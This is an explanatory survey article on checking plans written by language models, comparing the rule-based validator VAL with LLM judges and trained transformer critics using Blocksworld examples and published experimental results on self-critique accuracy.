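# Rule-based and learned critics for checking plans written by language models

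## What it means to check a plan

Plan checking, or plan validation, is the task of deciding whether each action in a proposed sequence is possible when its turn comes and whether the whole sequence achieves the intended result. It developed in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to find such sequences, where researchers needed a reliable way to check the output of one another's planners. It is now also used on plans written by large language models. A model such as GPT-4o can write a robot's task list, a travel itinerary or a series of software commands on request. These plans usually read well but may be impossible to carry out.

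A critic accepts or rejects a plan. A rule checker is a critic written as ordinary code that applies explicit rules without calling a model, so the same plan always gets the same verdict. A learned critic is a model that has learned to assess plans from training data rather than from explicit rules. Comparing the two requires a definition of an error, and the field of automated planning has an exact one for a large class of problems.

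### States, actions and goals

A *state* is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. By convention, any fact missing from the list is false. An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false; all other facts stay the same. A *goal* is a list of facts that must hold at the end. A *plan* is a sequence of intended actions, which a critic judges before any of them happen. A *trace* is the record of the actions taken, which a critic judges during or after execution. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a valid plan: each action's preconditions hold in the state where it is taken, and the last state satisfies the goal.

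Planning researchers mostly write these descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL description has a *domain*, which contains the kinds of fact and the rules for each action and stays the same across problems, and a *problem*, which contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. For instance, the precondition for picking up a block is `(and (clear ?ob) (ontable ?ob) (handempty))`, where `?ob` stands for whichever block the plan names.

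That rule belongs to Blocksworld, the usual small example, in which a robot arm rearranges lettered blocks on a table and can hold one block at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing rests on it and the arm is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty |
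| put down X | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X |
| stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |
| unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

### The procedure

Checking a plan against such rules is bookkeeping:

1. Set the current state to the initial state.
2. Take the next action and look up each of its preconditions in the current state. If one is missing, stop, reject the plan, and report the action and the missing fact.
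3. Otherwise delete the facts that the action makes false and add the facts that it makes true. The result is the new current state. Return to step 2 until no actions remain.
4. Look up every goal fact in the final state. Accept the plan if all of them hold.

In symbols, write $pre(a)$, $add(a)$ and $del(a)$ for the preconditions of an action $a$, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. An action $a_i$ is applicable in state $s_i$ only if $pre(a_i) \subseteq s_i$, and it then leads to

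$$s_{i+1} = (s_i \setminus del(a_i)) \cup add(a_i).$$

A plan of $n$ actions is valid if every action is applicable in turn and the final state $s_n$ contains the goal. The procedure stops at the first inapplicable action because the formula defines a next state only for applicable actions.

These checks take one pass through the plan. Finding a plan is much harder. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La et al., 2025) notes that planning is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This difference in difficulty is a large part of the appeal of having a language model guess a plan and a program check it.

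Most researchers check plans with VAL. It began as a tool for the third International Planning Competition, where it validated several thousand plans from the competing planners (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004, *VAL*). The version on the competition's download page (ICAPS, *Resources*) checks syntax and object types as well as validity. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a paper on training language models to recover from their mistakes, still uses VAL to check Blocksworld plans of up to 42 actions.

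### One plan, with and without its second step

Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The plan below has six actions, and the last column shows the state the checker computes after each one.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | C on A; A, B on table; B, C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A, B on table; A, B clear; holding C |
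| 2 | put down C | A, B, C on table; A, B, C clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up B | A, C on table; A, C clear; holding B |
| 4 | stack B on C | A, C on table; B on C; A, B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up A | C on table; B on C; B clear; holding A |
| 6 | stack A on B | C on table; B on C; A on B; A clear; hand empty |

Each action's preconditions appear in the row above it. The last row contains both goal facts, and VAL ends its report with "Plan valid".

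Now delete step 2. The arm lifts C and goes straight for B. Two of the three preconditions for picking up B hold (B is clear and on the table), but the hand is full. In the format of the VAL transcripts that Verma and colleagues print, the report on this plan is:

```
Checking next happening (time 1)
Deleting (on c a)
Deleting (clear c)
Deleting (handempty)
Adding (holding c)
Adding (clear a)
Checking next happening (time 2)
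Plan failed because of unsatisfied precondition in:
(pick-up b)
Plan failed to execute
Plan Repair Advice:
(pick-up b) has an unsatisfied precondition at time 2
(Set (handempty) to true)
```

A "happening" is VAL's term for a moment when one or more actions occur. The useful part of the output is the advice in the last line. Howey and colleagues added it because a long precondition often fails on a single fact, so VAL lists only the parts of the precondition that are false. VAL does not choose a repair. Putting C down or putting it back on A would empty the hand, but with the second repair the plan gets through two more actions and then fails when the arm tries to pick up A, which is now at the bottom of the pile.

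Language models often receive such messages in English. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) uses a template that lists the number of the failed step, then the unmet preconditions.

### Ways for a plan to be wrong

A missing step is only one kind of error, and small changes to the same plan produce the rest.

If a model answers that one should move C out of the way and then build the tower from the bottom up, its advice is correct but its plan is malformed, because it contains no action that a checker could look up. Developers usually put a parser in front of the checker to recover whatever actions it can. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 50 tasks in five domains, ten of them unsolvable. Its parser read PDDL-style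 lines and, when that failed, tried to convert short imperative sentences. Only 1.3% of the answers to solvable tasks remained malformed. A rule checker detects malformed plans reliably, but this error shows only that the checker can't read the plan, which may still be a good one.

A plan that starts by picking up D refers to a block that does not exist. A checker can catch this by looking up each name in the problem's list of objects, and similar lookups catch an object of the wrong type or an action with too few arguments. The severity of the error depends on the setting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues counted an unknown object in a complete plan as malformed output. When a model was acting one step at a time, they returned an error message and let it continue, reasoning that the environment can reject a malformed request without harm. But they ended the attempt after an inapplicable action,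 because such an action might be dangerous or illegal in a deployed system.

Violated preconditions, like the full hand above, were the most common failure in the same experiments. Under each of six prompting strategies, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action, and such plans made up 89% of all failures. The researchers tested two sizes each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were already old when the paper came out, and deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. It seems more likely that violated preconditions still account for most failures, but this would also need to be measured again.

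A plan can also fail to reach the goal even though every action in it is possible. For example, a plan might unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. All four actions can be carried out, and A ends up on B as required, but the plan fails the goal test because B is still on the table. On average, such plans made up between 2.5% and 9% of the total, depending on the strategy, but the share was higher in some cases. With the plainest prompt, the smaller Gemini model wrote executable plans for 45% of the solvable tasks but reached the goal in only 25%.

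Suppose next that the arm rests C on top of B for a moment, lifts it again, and continues with the original plan. The resulting eight-action plan is valid but contains two unnecessary steps. The minimum is six actions, because each of the three blocks has to move at least once and every move takes a lift and a release. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score a successful plan by dividing the shortest possible length by the actual length, which gives 6/8, or 0.75, here. A checker can easily count a plan's actions, but the shortest length has to be computed separately. The researchers did this by searching outward through all reachable states, which is practical for small problems but quickly becomes impractical for large ones.

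The same eight actions become a worse plan if the person who wanted the tower also said that C is heavy and must never rest on B. This is a constraint, which restricts the steps of a plan as well as its final state. The four Blocksworld rules don't cover weight, so a checker that applies them accepts the plan. Someone has to add the constraint, for example as an extra precondition of `stack`. Two of the five domains in the experiments above have constraints of this kind. In one, a server can take on traffic only while it has spare capacity, and in the other, a patient who needs isolation can go only to an isolation bed.

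Those are hard constraints, with a definite yes or no answer. Soft constraints, such as a relaxed pace, are matters of taste or degree and don't fit this scheme well. Howey and colleagues, who used VAL in operations planning for the Mars lander Beagle 2, observed that some human goals are political, ambiguous or even secret, and that no planning language can express them. They therefore had people write the plan and used VAL to test the parts the language could express.

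The last error is in the goal itself. Suppose that whoever translated the request into PDDL wrote `(on a b)` but forgot `(on b c)`. The four-action plan that failed the goal test now passes. The correct six-action plan also passes, so testing the checker on a known good plan would not reveal the mistake. A rule checker cannot detect this error because it judges plans against the written goal. To find it, a person or a model has to compare the formal goal with the original request.

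### Wrong verdicts

A critic makes a *false acceptance* when it passes an invalid plan and a *false rejection* when it refuses a valid one. The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid plans that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid plans that it refuses. Accuracy alone can make a useless critic look good. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly judged 398 of 500 plans, or 79.6%, in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. A critic that refused every plan would have scored 79.4%, and GPT-4 refused 100 of the 103 valid plans.

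The two mistakes also have different consequences. A false acceptance results in somebody carrying out a bad plan, whereas a false rejection discards a good one and may only require another attempt.

A checker is *sound* if it accepts only plans that are valid under its own description of the world. The procedure above is sound, and it also accepts every plan that is valid under that description. Apart from bugs in the program, it therefore makes no mistakes relative to its rules. It can still accept plans that would fail in the world or reject plans that would work, because the rules themselves may be wrong, and a small error can be enough. For example, the `unstack` rule in the Blocksworld sample prompts of Verma and colleagues leaves out one effect. A block that the arm lifts should stop being clear, but under the rule as printed it stays clear.

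Under that rule, the tower plan still passes if "put down C" is replaced with "stack C on C". Both preconditions hold, because the hand is holding C and C still counts as clear. In the new state, C is on C and the hand is empty again. The other four actions go through as before, the final state has A on B and B on C, and the checker accepts the plan. The checker is still sound, because the plan is valid under these rules. If the rules instead omitted that `put-down` empties the hand, the checker would reject the correct plan at step 3.

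Howey and colleagues argued for a common validator because even planners that had been proved sound could disagree, since each proof relied on its authors' own reading of the planning language. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply the point to language models. Any guarantee from a system that combines a model with a checker comes from the soundness of the checker, and writing the checker can be substantial work outside simple puzzles. A simulator can take the checker's place, but someone has to write the simulator too.

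*Coverage* is the share of possible faults in a plan that a critic can detect. The Blocksworld rules and a goal cover unreadable actions, unknown blocks, impossible steps and missed goals, but not the weight of C or a mistake in the goal itself. A checker can be sound and still have poor coverage. Outside small examples, coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of what can go wrong.

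### Critics that learn

There are two ways to make a learned critic. One is to train a model specifically to check plans. Sarrof and colleagues give a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, the initial state, the plan and the goal as one sequence, and train it to decide whether the plan is valid. The transformer isn't given a checking procedure, so it has to learn something equivalent from examples. The researchers study whether a model trained on short plans can still judge long ones.

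This kind of training needs plans already marked valid or invalid, and a rule checker can mark many of them. Verma and colleagues use VAL for this, and they use its comments on each step to train a model that writes plans and reasons about whether they are valid.

The other way is to prompt a general language model for a verdict, which makes it an LLM judge. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) includes such a prompt, which contains the problem and the suggested plan. The model must verify the plan by reasoning step by step, then finish with one of three set phrases, which say that the plan is correct, that the plan is wrong, or that the goal is not reached. The phrases are fixed so that ordinary code can read the result.

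An LLM judge doesn't need PDDL. It can read the customer's original wording, such as a remark about a heavy block or a wish for a relaxed pace, so it could in principle notice errors that lie outside any rule set. But it isn't guaranteed to catch any of them, including those that a few lines of code would catch every time. Stechly and colleagues doubt that a model that plans badly will check well just because checking is the easier task. Checking is easier for algorithms, but if a language model answers by something closer to recall, it has no particular reason to find checking easier.

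### Plans and traces

When a rule checker works through a plan, it computes the state after "pick up B" from the rule. It does not look at the block. If the gripper slips, the plan was valid and there is still no tower. To find that out, a critic has to judge the trace, and to do so it needs observations. (Usage varies here: Howey and colleagues apply the word "trace" to the computed sequence of states.)

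*PLanAR* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, uses GPT-5.2 as a critic of this sort. The model examines the scene before an action to decide whether each precondition holds, and again afterward to decide whether the effects do. In one case, after the robot tried to pick up a packet of Oreos, the effect check found that the gripper was empty and the action had failed, which no check of the plan could have revealed. These checks take time, though. One precondition check, for a can on a table, took about 11 seconds.

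Checking only a run's outcome is not enough, because the run can reach the goal despite an illegal step along the way.

A *gate* falls between the two. It checks each proposed action just before execution and can block it. The rules for checking plans also work here unchanged. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a step-by-step environment that uses VAL to validate, at each turn, all the actions so far plus the proposed one. In their tests, an inapplicable action ended the run instead of being returned to the model, and about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended this way. GPT-4o solved at most 40% of those tasks when acting step by step, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out a whole plan first. The models could request the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

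The same researchers also tried an LLM judge as an additional gate, using a second call to the same model to review every action before it was executed. The share of runs that ended in a violated precondition fell from 67% to 66%. The judge read the same history as the model it was judging, and neither had a fresh view of the state.

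## Blocksworld: an exact validator against language models as critics

Researchers have argued since 2023 over whether a language model can check its own plans, and much of their evidence comes from Blocksworld. The domain suits the question because the validator VAL judges every plan correctly. Researchers can ask a language model to judge a set of plans, run VAL on the same plans and count the model's mistakes. They can also replace the model with VAL as the critic and measure how much better the final plans are without those mistakes.

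### GPT-4 as its own critic

By 2023 several papers had claimed that language models give better answers when they criticise their own drafts and try again. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this claim on 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 read an English description of the domain, one solved example and a new problem, and wrote a plan. A second call to GPT-4 read the description, the problem and the plan, decided whether the plan was valid, and explained any fault it found, with no prescribed format. GPT-4 then used these comments to write a new plan. The loop stopped when the second call approved a plan or after 15 rounds, and the validator VAL graded the last plan.

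The researchers also ran the planner once with no critic, and ran the loop again with VAL in the judge's place:

| Critic | Problems solved (of 100) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 3.48 |
| VAL | 88 | 4.18 |

Planning with GPT-4's criticism solved 15 more problems, and planning with VAL's solved 48 more. GPT-4's criticism may have contributed little to its 15. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that a loop gives the planner extra attempts, some of which would succeed anyway.

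The judge approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but it also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false acceptance rate of 84%. Of the 92 plans it approved, 41% were invalid.

The 84% is the share of failed runs that ended in a false approval. The researchers scored the judge only on the last plan of each run, and most plans became the last plan because the judge approved them. They did not count the bad plans it caught in earlier rounds. A user of the system would care about this figure, but it overstates how often GPT-4 approves a bad plan on a single reading.

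In the same paper, the researchers varied how much feedback VAL gave the planner. With only "valid" or "invalid", GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems. It solved 43 when the feedback also included the first error, and the same number when it included every error. The researchers concluded that detail has little influence as long as the verdict is right. A difference of six problems in 50 is too small to support much of a conclusion either way.

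### Separating the verdict from the advice

Stechly and colleagues, from the same group at Arizona State University, separately measured the three jobs a model does when it criticises itself: guessing a plan, passing or failing it, and writing advice for the next guess. They tested GPT-4-0613 on Blocksworld, its disguised version Mystery Blocksworld, and two puzzles whose answers are easy to verify. One puzzle was to colour a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and the other was to combine four numbers to make 24.

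On 500 Blocksworld plans, GPT-4 passed 64 of the 345 invalid ones (18.6%) and refused 24 of the 155 valid ones (15.5%). (The paper gives its accuracy as 71.8%, but these counts imply 82.4%, so either one of the figures is wrong or some verdicts fell into neither column.) A judge that catches four bad plans out of five sounds much better than the one in the earlier experiment. But the loop gives it many chances to slip. Suppose that GPT-4 cannot solve a problem at all, and that the judge passes each bad plan with probability 0.186, independently of the others. The chance that it passes at least one in 15 rounds is

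$$1 - (1 - 0.186)^{15} \approx 0.95.$$

This estimate is rough because real verdicts on similar plans are not independent, but it shows how a moderate false acceptance rate can lead to a false approval in most failed runs. Even a 5% rate would give a 54% chance of a false approval. With VAL the chance is zero, and if the planner cannot solve a problem, the run ends when it reaches the round limit.

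False rejections do a different kind of damage, because they make the loop discard correct answers. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings, so the loop continued past them and usually timed out on a worse answer. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 graphs in a single attempt but only 2 when it criticised its own answers. Similarly, in Mystery Blocksworld it rejected almost every valid plan, and the score fell from 4 to 0.

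The written advice also contained errors. In the planning domains, GPT-4 often misreported whether a precondition held. In the game of 24, its verdict sometimes contradicted its own calculation. Given expressions that all equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but judged only 79.1% correct.

To test whether accurate advice matters, the researchers had VAL judge the plans and varied what they showed GPT-4. In the last three rows below, GPT-4 gets the original prompt every time, without its earlier attempts or any comment on them.

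| What happens after a plan | Blocksworld (of 100) | Mystery Blocksworld (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, one attempt only | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges and advises | 55 | 0 |
| VAL gives a verdict only | 60 | 10 |
| VAL names the first error | 87 | 8 |
| VAL names every error | 83 | 6 |
| same prompt up to 15 times, VAL picks | 68 | 9 |
| same prompt up to 25 times, VAL picks | 72 | 14 |
| same prompt 15 times, commonest plan wins | 42 | 4 |

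GPT-4 solved 72 Blocksworld problems with 25 fresh guesses and a sound checker, without receiving any criticism. This method also needs less text per attempt than the feedback loop, because its prompts stay the same length. In the loop, each new prompt repeats all the earlier plans and comments, so the total text grows with the square of the number of rounds. Without a checker, choosing the most common of 15 plans solved 42 problems (last row), hardly more than a single attempt.

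Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that a language model is best used as a source of ideas. They recommend the LLM-Modulo design, in which external checkers decide which of a model's proposals to keep. Their results support this, with one exception that they discuss only briefly. With 15 attempts per problem, GPT-4 solved 87 of 100 Blocksworld problems when the checker named the first error, and 68 when it made fresh guesses. That gap is unlikely to be noise, so accurate feedback did help there. It made no visible difference in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because a message about meaningless predicates gave GPT-4 little useful information.

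### Making the model write out each state

The reply came in December 2025 from Bernd Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* keeps the basic loop, with one model as both planner and critic, but tells the critic how to check. The prompt contains the PDDL domain, the problem and the plan, and for each action the model has to do three things:

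1. Copy the action's preconditions from the domain definition.
2. Decide whether each one holds.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

Another instruction tells the model not to skip steps. Except for the final goal test, this is VAL's procedure carried out in text.

The main experiments used an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The planner saw 16 solved problems before writing its first plan. After each rejection, the loop added the failed plan and its critique to the prompt, for up to ten rounds. VAL graded only the final plan. For the best Blocksworld results, the critic also saw eight worked examples of checking. The researchers wrote one by hand, had the model produce the others, and kept examples whose verdicts agreed with a validator, so a rule checker helped prepare the critic but did not assist it during the run.

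One of the printed runs starts with block 5 on 2, 2 on 1, and 1 on 4, while block 3 is alone on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. Step 9 of Gemini's first plan is to pick up block 2, which by then has 3 on top of it. The second plan is to lift 3 off first, but by then 5 is on top of 3. The third plan builds the right tower, but its next step is to pick up block 1 from the table, although 1 is on 4. The critic catches all three faults and identifies the step and the missing fact each time, much as VAL would. In the last critique, it approves an eight-action plan, which is valid although the last two actions needlessly lift 1 off 4 and put it back. The critic tracks the state less carefully than VAL does. After step 6 it lists block 3 as both clear and not clear, though the error did no harm in this case.

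On 600 problems with three to five blocks, the first plans were valid 49.8% of the time. One critique per round raised this to 85.5%, and taking the majority verdict of five independent critiques of each plan raised it to 89.3%. With VAL as critic, the same planner reached 91.5%. The 95% confidence intervals on the last two figures are about 2.5 points either way, so they overlap.

The margin was larger in some other cases. As a measure of each critic's quality, the table also shows the improvement it produced as a share of the improvement VAL produced with the same planner. Only the two rows marked "vote" used five critiques.

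| Problems | No critic | Gemini as critic | VAL as critic | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks (vote) | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (vote) | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% | all |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
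| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

By this measure GPT-4 in 2023 achieved 31%, or 15 problems out of a possible 48.

Logistics problems involve moving packages between cities by truck and plane, and the hard set has up to four cities and eight packages. Scores there stayed low mainly because the planner was weak. Even with perfect verdicts, Gemini found a valid plan for only 38.8% of the problems. The planner also limited scores in Mystery Blocksworld, where the critic did as well as VAL. In the hard Mini-Grid problems, where a robot must find its way through rooms using keys, the critic itself did badly and achieved less than a third of the available gain. Long problem descriptions may have contributed, since the researchers ended a Mini-Grid run early when its prompt grew too long.

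False acceptances were again the most frequent mistake, and false rejections were very rare. On a validation set of 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, one critique per round led to 79.7% valid plans, two to 84.5%, and five to 84.6%. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two critiques either one could block a plan. That rule suits a critic whose mistakes are mostly false acceptances, which may explain why two critiques did as well as five. The extra critiques roughly doubled the number of model calls, from 6,300 with one critique to 12,200 with two and 14,000 with five.

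Some other models also improved. On the problems with three to five blocks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, improved slightly in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld. Results also varied widely across other domains with 21 problems each. Scores rose from 4.7% to 91.4% in a satellite domain, but only from 0% to 7.6% in a planetary-rover domain.

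### How both results can hold

The DeepMind researchers removed parts of the critique prompt one after another and tested the loop again on the 1,000 validation problems. All four versions below lack worked examples.

| Critique prompt | First plan valid | Valid after up to ten critiques | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| full instructions | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| no PDDL domain | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
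| no domain, no three-step procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| only told to verify the plan by chain of thought | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With only the instruction to reason in writing before answering ("chain of thought"), self-criticism gained 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The number of calls falls along with the score because a lenient critic ends the loop sooner. At 3.4 calls per problem, the average run completed fewer than two rounds of planning and checking, compared with about three under the full instructions. All four cases used the same planner, problems and permitted number of rounds, so the differences come from the critic.

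A second experiment tests Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critique templates of Stechly and colleagues, with one solved example for the planner. In English, self-criticism raised the score from 18.5% to 19.2% with the template for a formatted verdict alone, and from 20.3% to 29.7% with the template that required reasoning first. In PDDL, the scores rose from 40.3% to 47.3% and from 39.2% to 65.0%, respectively. The newer model therefore gains almost nothing from self-criticism with the plainest English template, much as the sceptics would have predicted, but it is a useful critic when it reasons over formal rules.

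This makes sense in view of what the task demands. To judge step 9 of a plan in one go, a model has to work out where every block is after eight moves. If it has just written down the state after step 8, it only has to look up two or three facts in the text above. The sceptics' doubts rested on the idea that a model answers by something like recall, and the new prompt asks for very little of that. (Which kinds of plan a transformer can learn to verify at all is a separate, theoretical question.)

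It is unclear how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from the prompt and how much from the model. Neither paper tests GPT-4-0613 with the state-by-state prompt, and Gemma 2's failure in Blocksworld shows that the prompt alone is not enough.

Stechly and colleagues want a guarantee that a system can depend on its critic, while Bohnet and colleagues ask whether the average result improves. It improves a lot, with 89.3% of plans valid, but about one returned plan in ten is still invalid, and the critic's approval does not show which one.

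The sceptics' strongest argument is that anyone who can write the best critique prompt can also run VAL, without any model calls. The prompt contains the full PDDL domain and problem, which is all VAL needs to check a plan exactly. The DeepMind researchers answer that most tasks worth planning, such as holiday trips and meetings, have no such checker. That is true, but there is much less evidence that self-criticism works on those tasks. The researchers' own test in English ended at 29.7%, and it still used Blocksworld.

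### A judge for single actions

In experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues from October 2026, an LLM judge that reviewed each action before execution barely changed how many runs ended in a violated precondition. At first, this seems to confirm the sceptics' view.

Adding the judge also raised timeouts from 0.6% to 15.0% of runs on solvable tasks and increased token use by a factor of 1.8. Each model's turn limit was three times the length of the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20, and every rejected proposal used up a turn. GPT-4o solved 40% of the solvable tasks without the judge and 35% with it. GPT-4o-mini fell from 7.5% to zero, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell from 12.5% to 10%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 32.5%. With 40 solvable tasks and one run per setting, most of these differences are one to three tasks, and none is statistically significant. The experiment shows that the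 judge brought no large benefit, but not that it did harm.

Self-criticism with the DeepMind prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 21 points, but GPT-4o did not help when it judged single actions. The most likely reason is that the two critics had different information. The DeepMind critic started from the initial state and wrote out every later state itself. The judge read the history of the run, which showed only an acknowledgement after each successful action. The current state appeared there only if the acting model had asked to see it, which it seldom did, and the judge had no tools for requesting it. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including their domains, so the comparison is only suggestive.

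The same study includes a second kind of self-criticism, for complete plans, in which the critic could report only faults of form: unknown names, wrong numbers of arguments, and bad formatting. The researchers imposed this limit because they considered a model's judgment of preconditions unreliable. This method used about five times as many tokens as a plain prompt and never gained more than five points. The critic had little to find because hardly any of the answers were malformed.

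As in the DeepMind experiments, the models here were all older ones not trained for long reasoning. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, might well write out intermediate states without being told to.

### What is known about newer models

Recent measurements are mostly of planning. The usual benchmark is PlanBench, which includes Blocksworld, Logistics and disguised versions of both. It is also the source of the 600 problems with three to five blocks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two newer models on four PlanBench problem sets as a baseline for their own system. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 96.8% and 99.2%, with 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld, and GPT-5.4 scored between 7.3% and 49.3%, with 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld.

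The GPT-5.4 scores are hard to trust. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% on the same four sets. It also graded every answer in the study by comparing it with a reference plan, although a planning problem often has several valid plans that look quite different. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores varied by 6 to 10 points depending on the problem set. VAL would have determined whether each plan was valid, once a parser had turned the answers into actions.

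Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, did use VAL, and on much harder problems. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Theirs have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. The revised version of May 2026 covers 360 new problems from eight domains:

| Planner | All problems (of 360) | Same problems with disguised names | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised |
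|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It ignores the meaning of names, so disguising them does not affect it. Without using any tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the plain problems and nearly matched it on the disguised ones. Gemini may have done well on the disguised problems partly because it recognised some of them, since its reasoning often identified Blocksworld from its structure. But in four other domains that it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were disguised.

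The dispute began with a planner that solved 40 of 100 easy problems, and planners have clearly improved a great deal since. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 problems, so a critic would have had many failures to catch. But a planning score does not measure how well the model would do as that critic. A reasoning model can draft, test and revise a plan before it answers, so its score combines planning with any checking it does along the way, and the two cannot be separated using the score alone.

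The best recent evidence on checking alone comes from smaller models with downloadable weights. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them on ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions from 13 planning domains. In one of its eight tasks, the model is given a plan and must give the number of the first invalid action, and a program grades the answer exactly. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B each answered 121 of 130 questions correctly (93.1%). The average across all models and settings, including very small models and direct answers without reasoning, was 45.5%.

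Finding the fault in a given plan was among the easier tasks for these models. When Qwen3.5-27B had to list every action possible in a given state, it was right only 39.2% of the time. At validation, it scored 93.1% when it reasoned in text but 55.4% when it wrote a Python program to compute the answer. Across the benchmark, such programs failed mostly because the model encoded the problem or searched it incorrectly.

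The 93.1% is encouraging, but it comes from a question about where the fault lies. It does not measure how often a model accepts an invalid plan or rejects a valid one, which are the error rates that started the dispute. Huang and colleagues also left out the large proprietary models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because of cost and reproducibility, while Corrêa and colleagues tested large proprietary models only as planners. There appears to be no published false acceptance or false rejection rate for any current frontier model on Blocksworld plans. Nor does anyone seem to have used a model newer than those of 2024 to repeat the 2023 comparison, in which a model and then VAL served as critic of the same planner.

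## Transformers trained to tell valid plans from invalid ones

Without written-out states to refer to, a transformer must process the whole plan in a fixed number of layers before classifying it as valid or invalid. In an ICML 2026 paper, Sarrof and colleagues study when a transformer trained on short plans can also classify long ones, an ability known as length generalisation. A learned critic needs this ability because it may have to check plans longer than any in its training set.

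They found that the answer depends on the rules of the domain, and in particular on whether an action can be redundant.

### Four kinds of domain

The paper distinguishes four kinds of domain, and a single lamp is enough to illustrate them:

| Kind | What its actions may do | The lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | make facts true, never false | It can go on but never off. |
| Well-formed | change every fact they list, every time | "Switch on" is possible only when the lamp is off, "switch off" only when it is on. |
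| General STRIPS | set facts to fixed values, even values they already have | "Switch on" is always possible, and does nothing if the lamp is already on. |
| Conditional effects | do different things in different states | One button turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. |

STRIPS, the classic way to describe actions, gives each action one fixed list of effects. Delete-free and well-formed domains are special cases of STRIPS. Delete-free problems mostly serve as simplifications that planners use to estimate how far away a goal is.

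Blocksworld is well-formed. Picking up a block has four effects, and its preconditions ensure that all four change something in any state a plan can reach. One wrong rule can break this property. If `unstack` leaves the lifted block clear, as in the faulty sample rule from Verma and colleagues, the effect of `put-down` that makes the block clear changes nothing.

### Counting and the last change

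In the Colors domain, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. In its well-formed version, you can add red to a bag only if the bag has no red, and remove red only if it has some. Additions and removals of red therefore alternate, and a critic can tell whether red is present by counting. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the value of a fact $p$ after $i$ actions is

$$v_i(p) = v_0(p) + \text{additions}_i(p) - \text{removals}_i(p).$$

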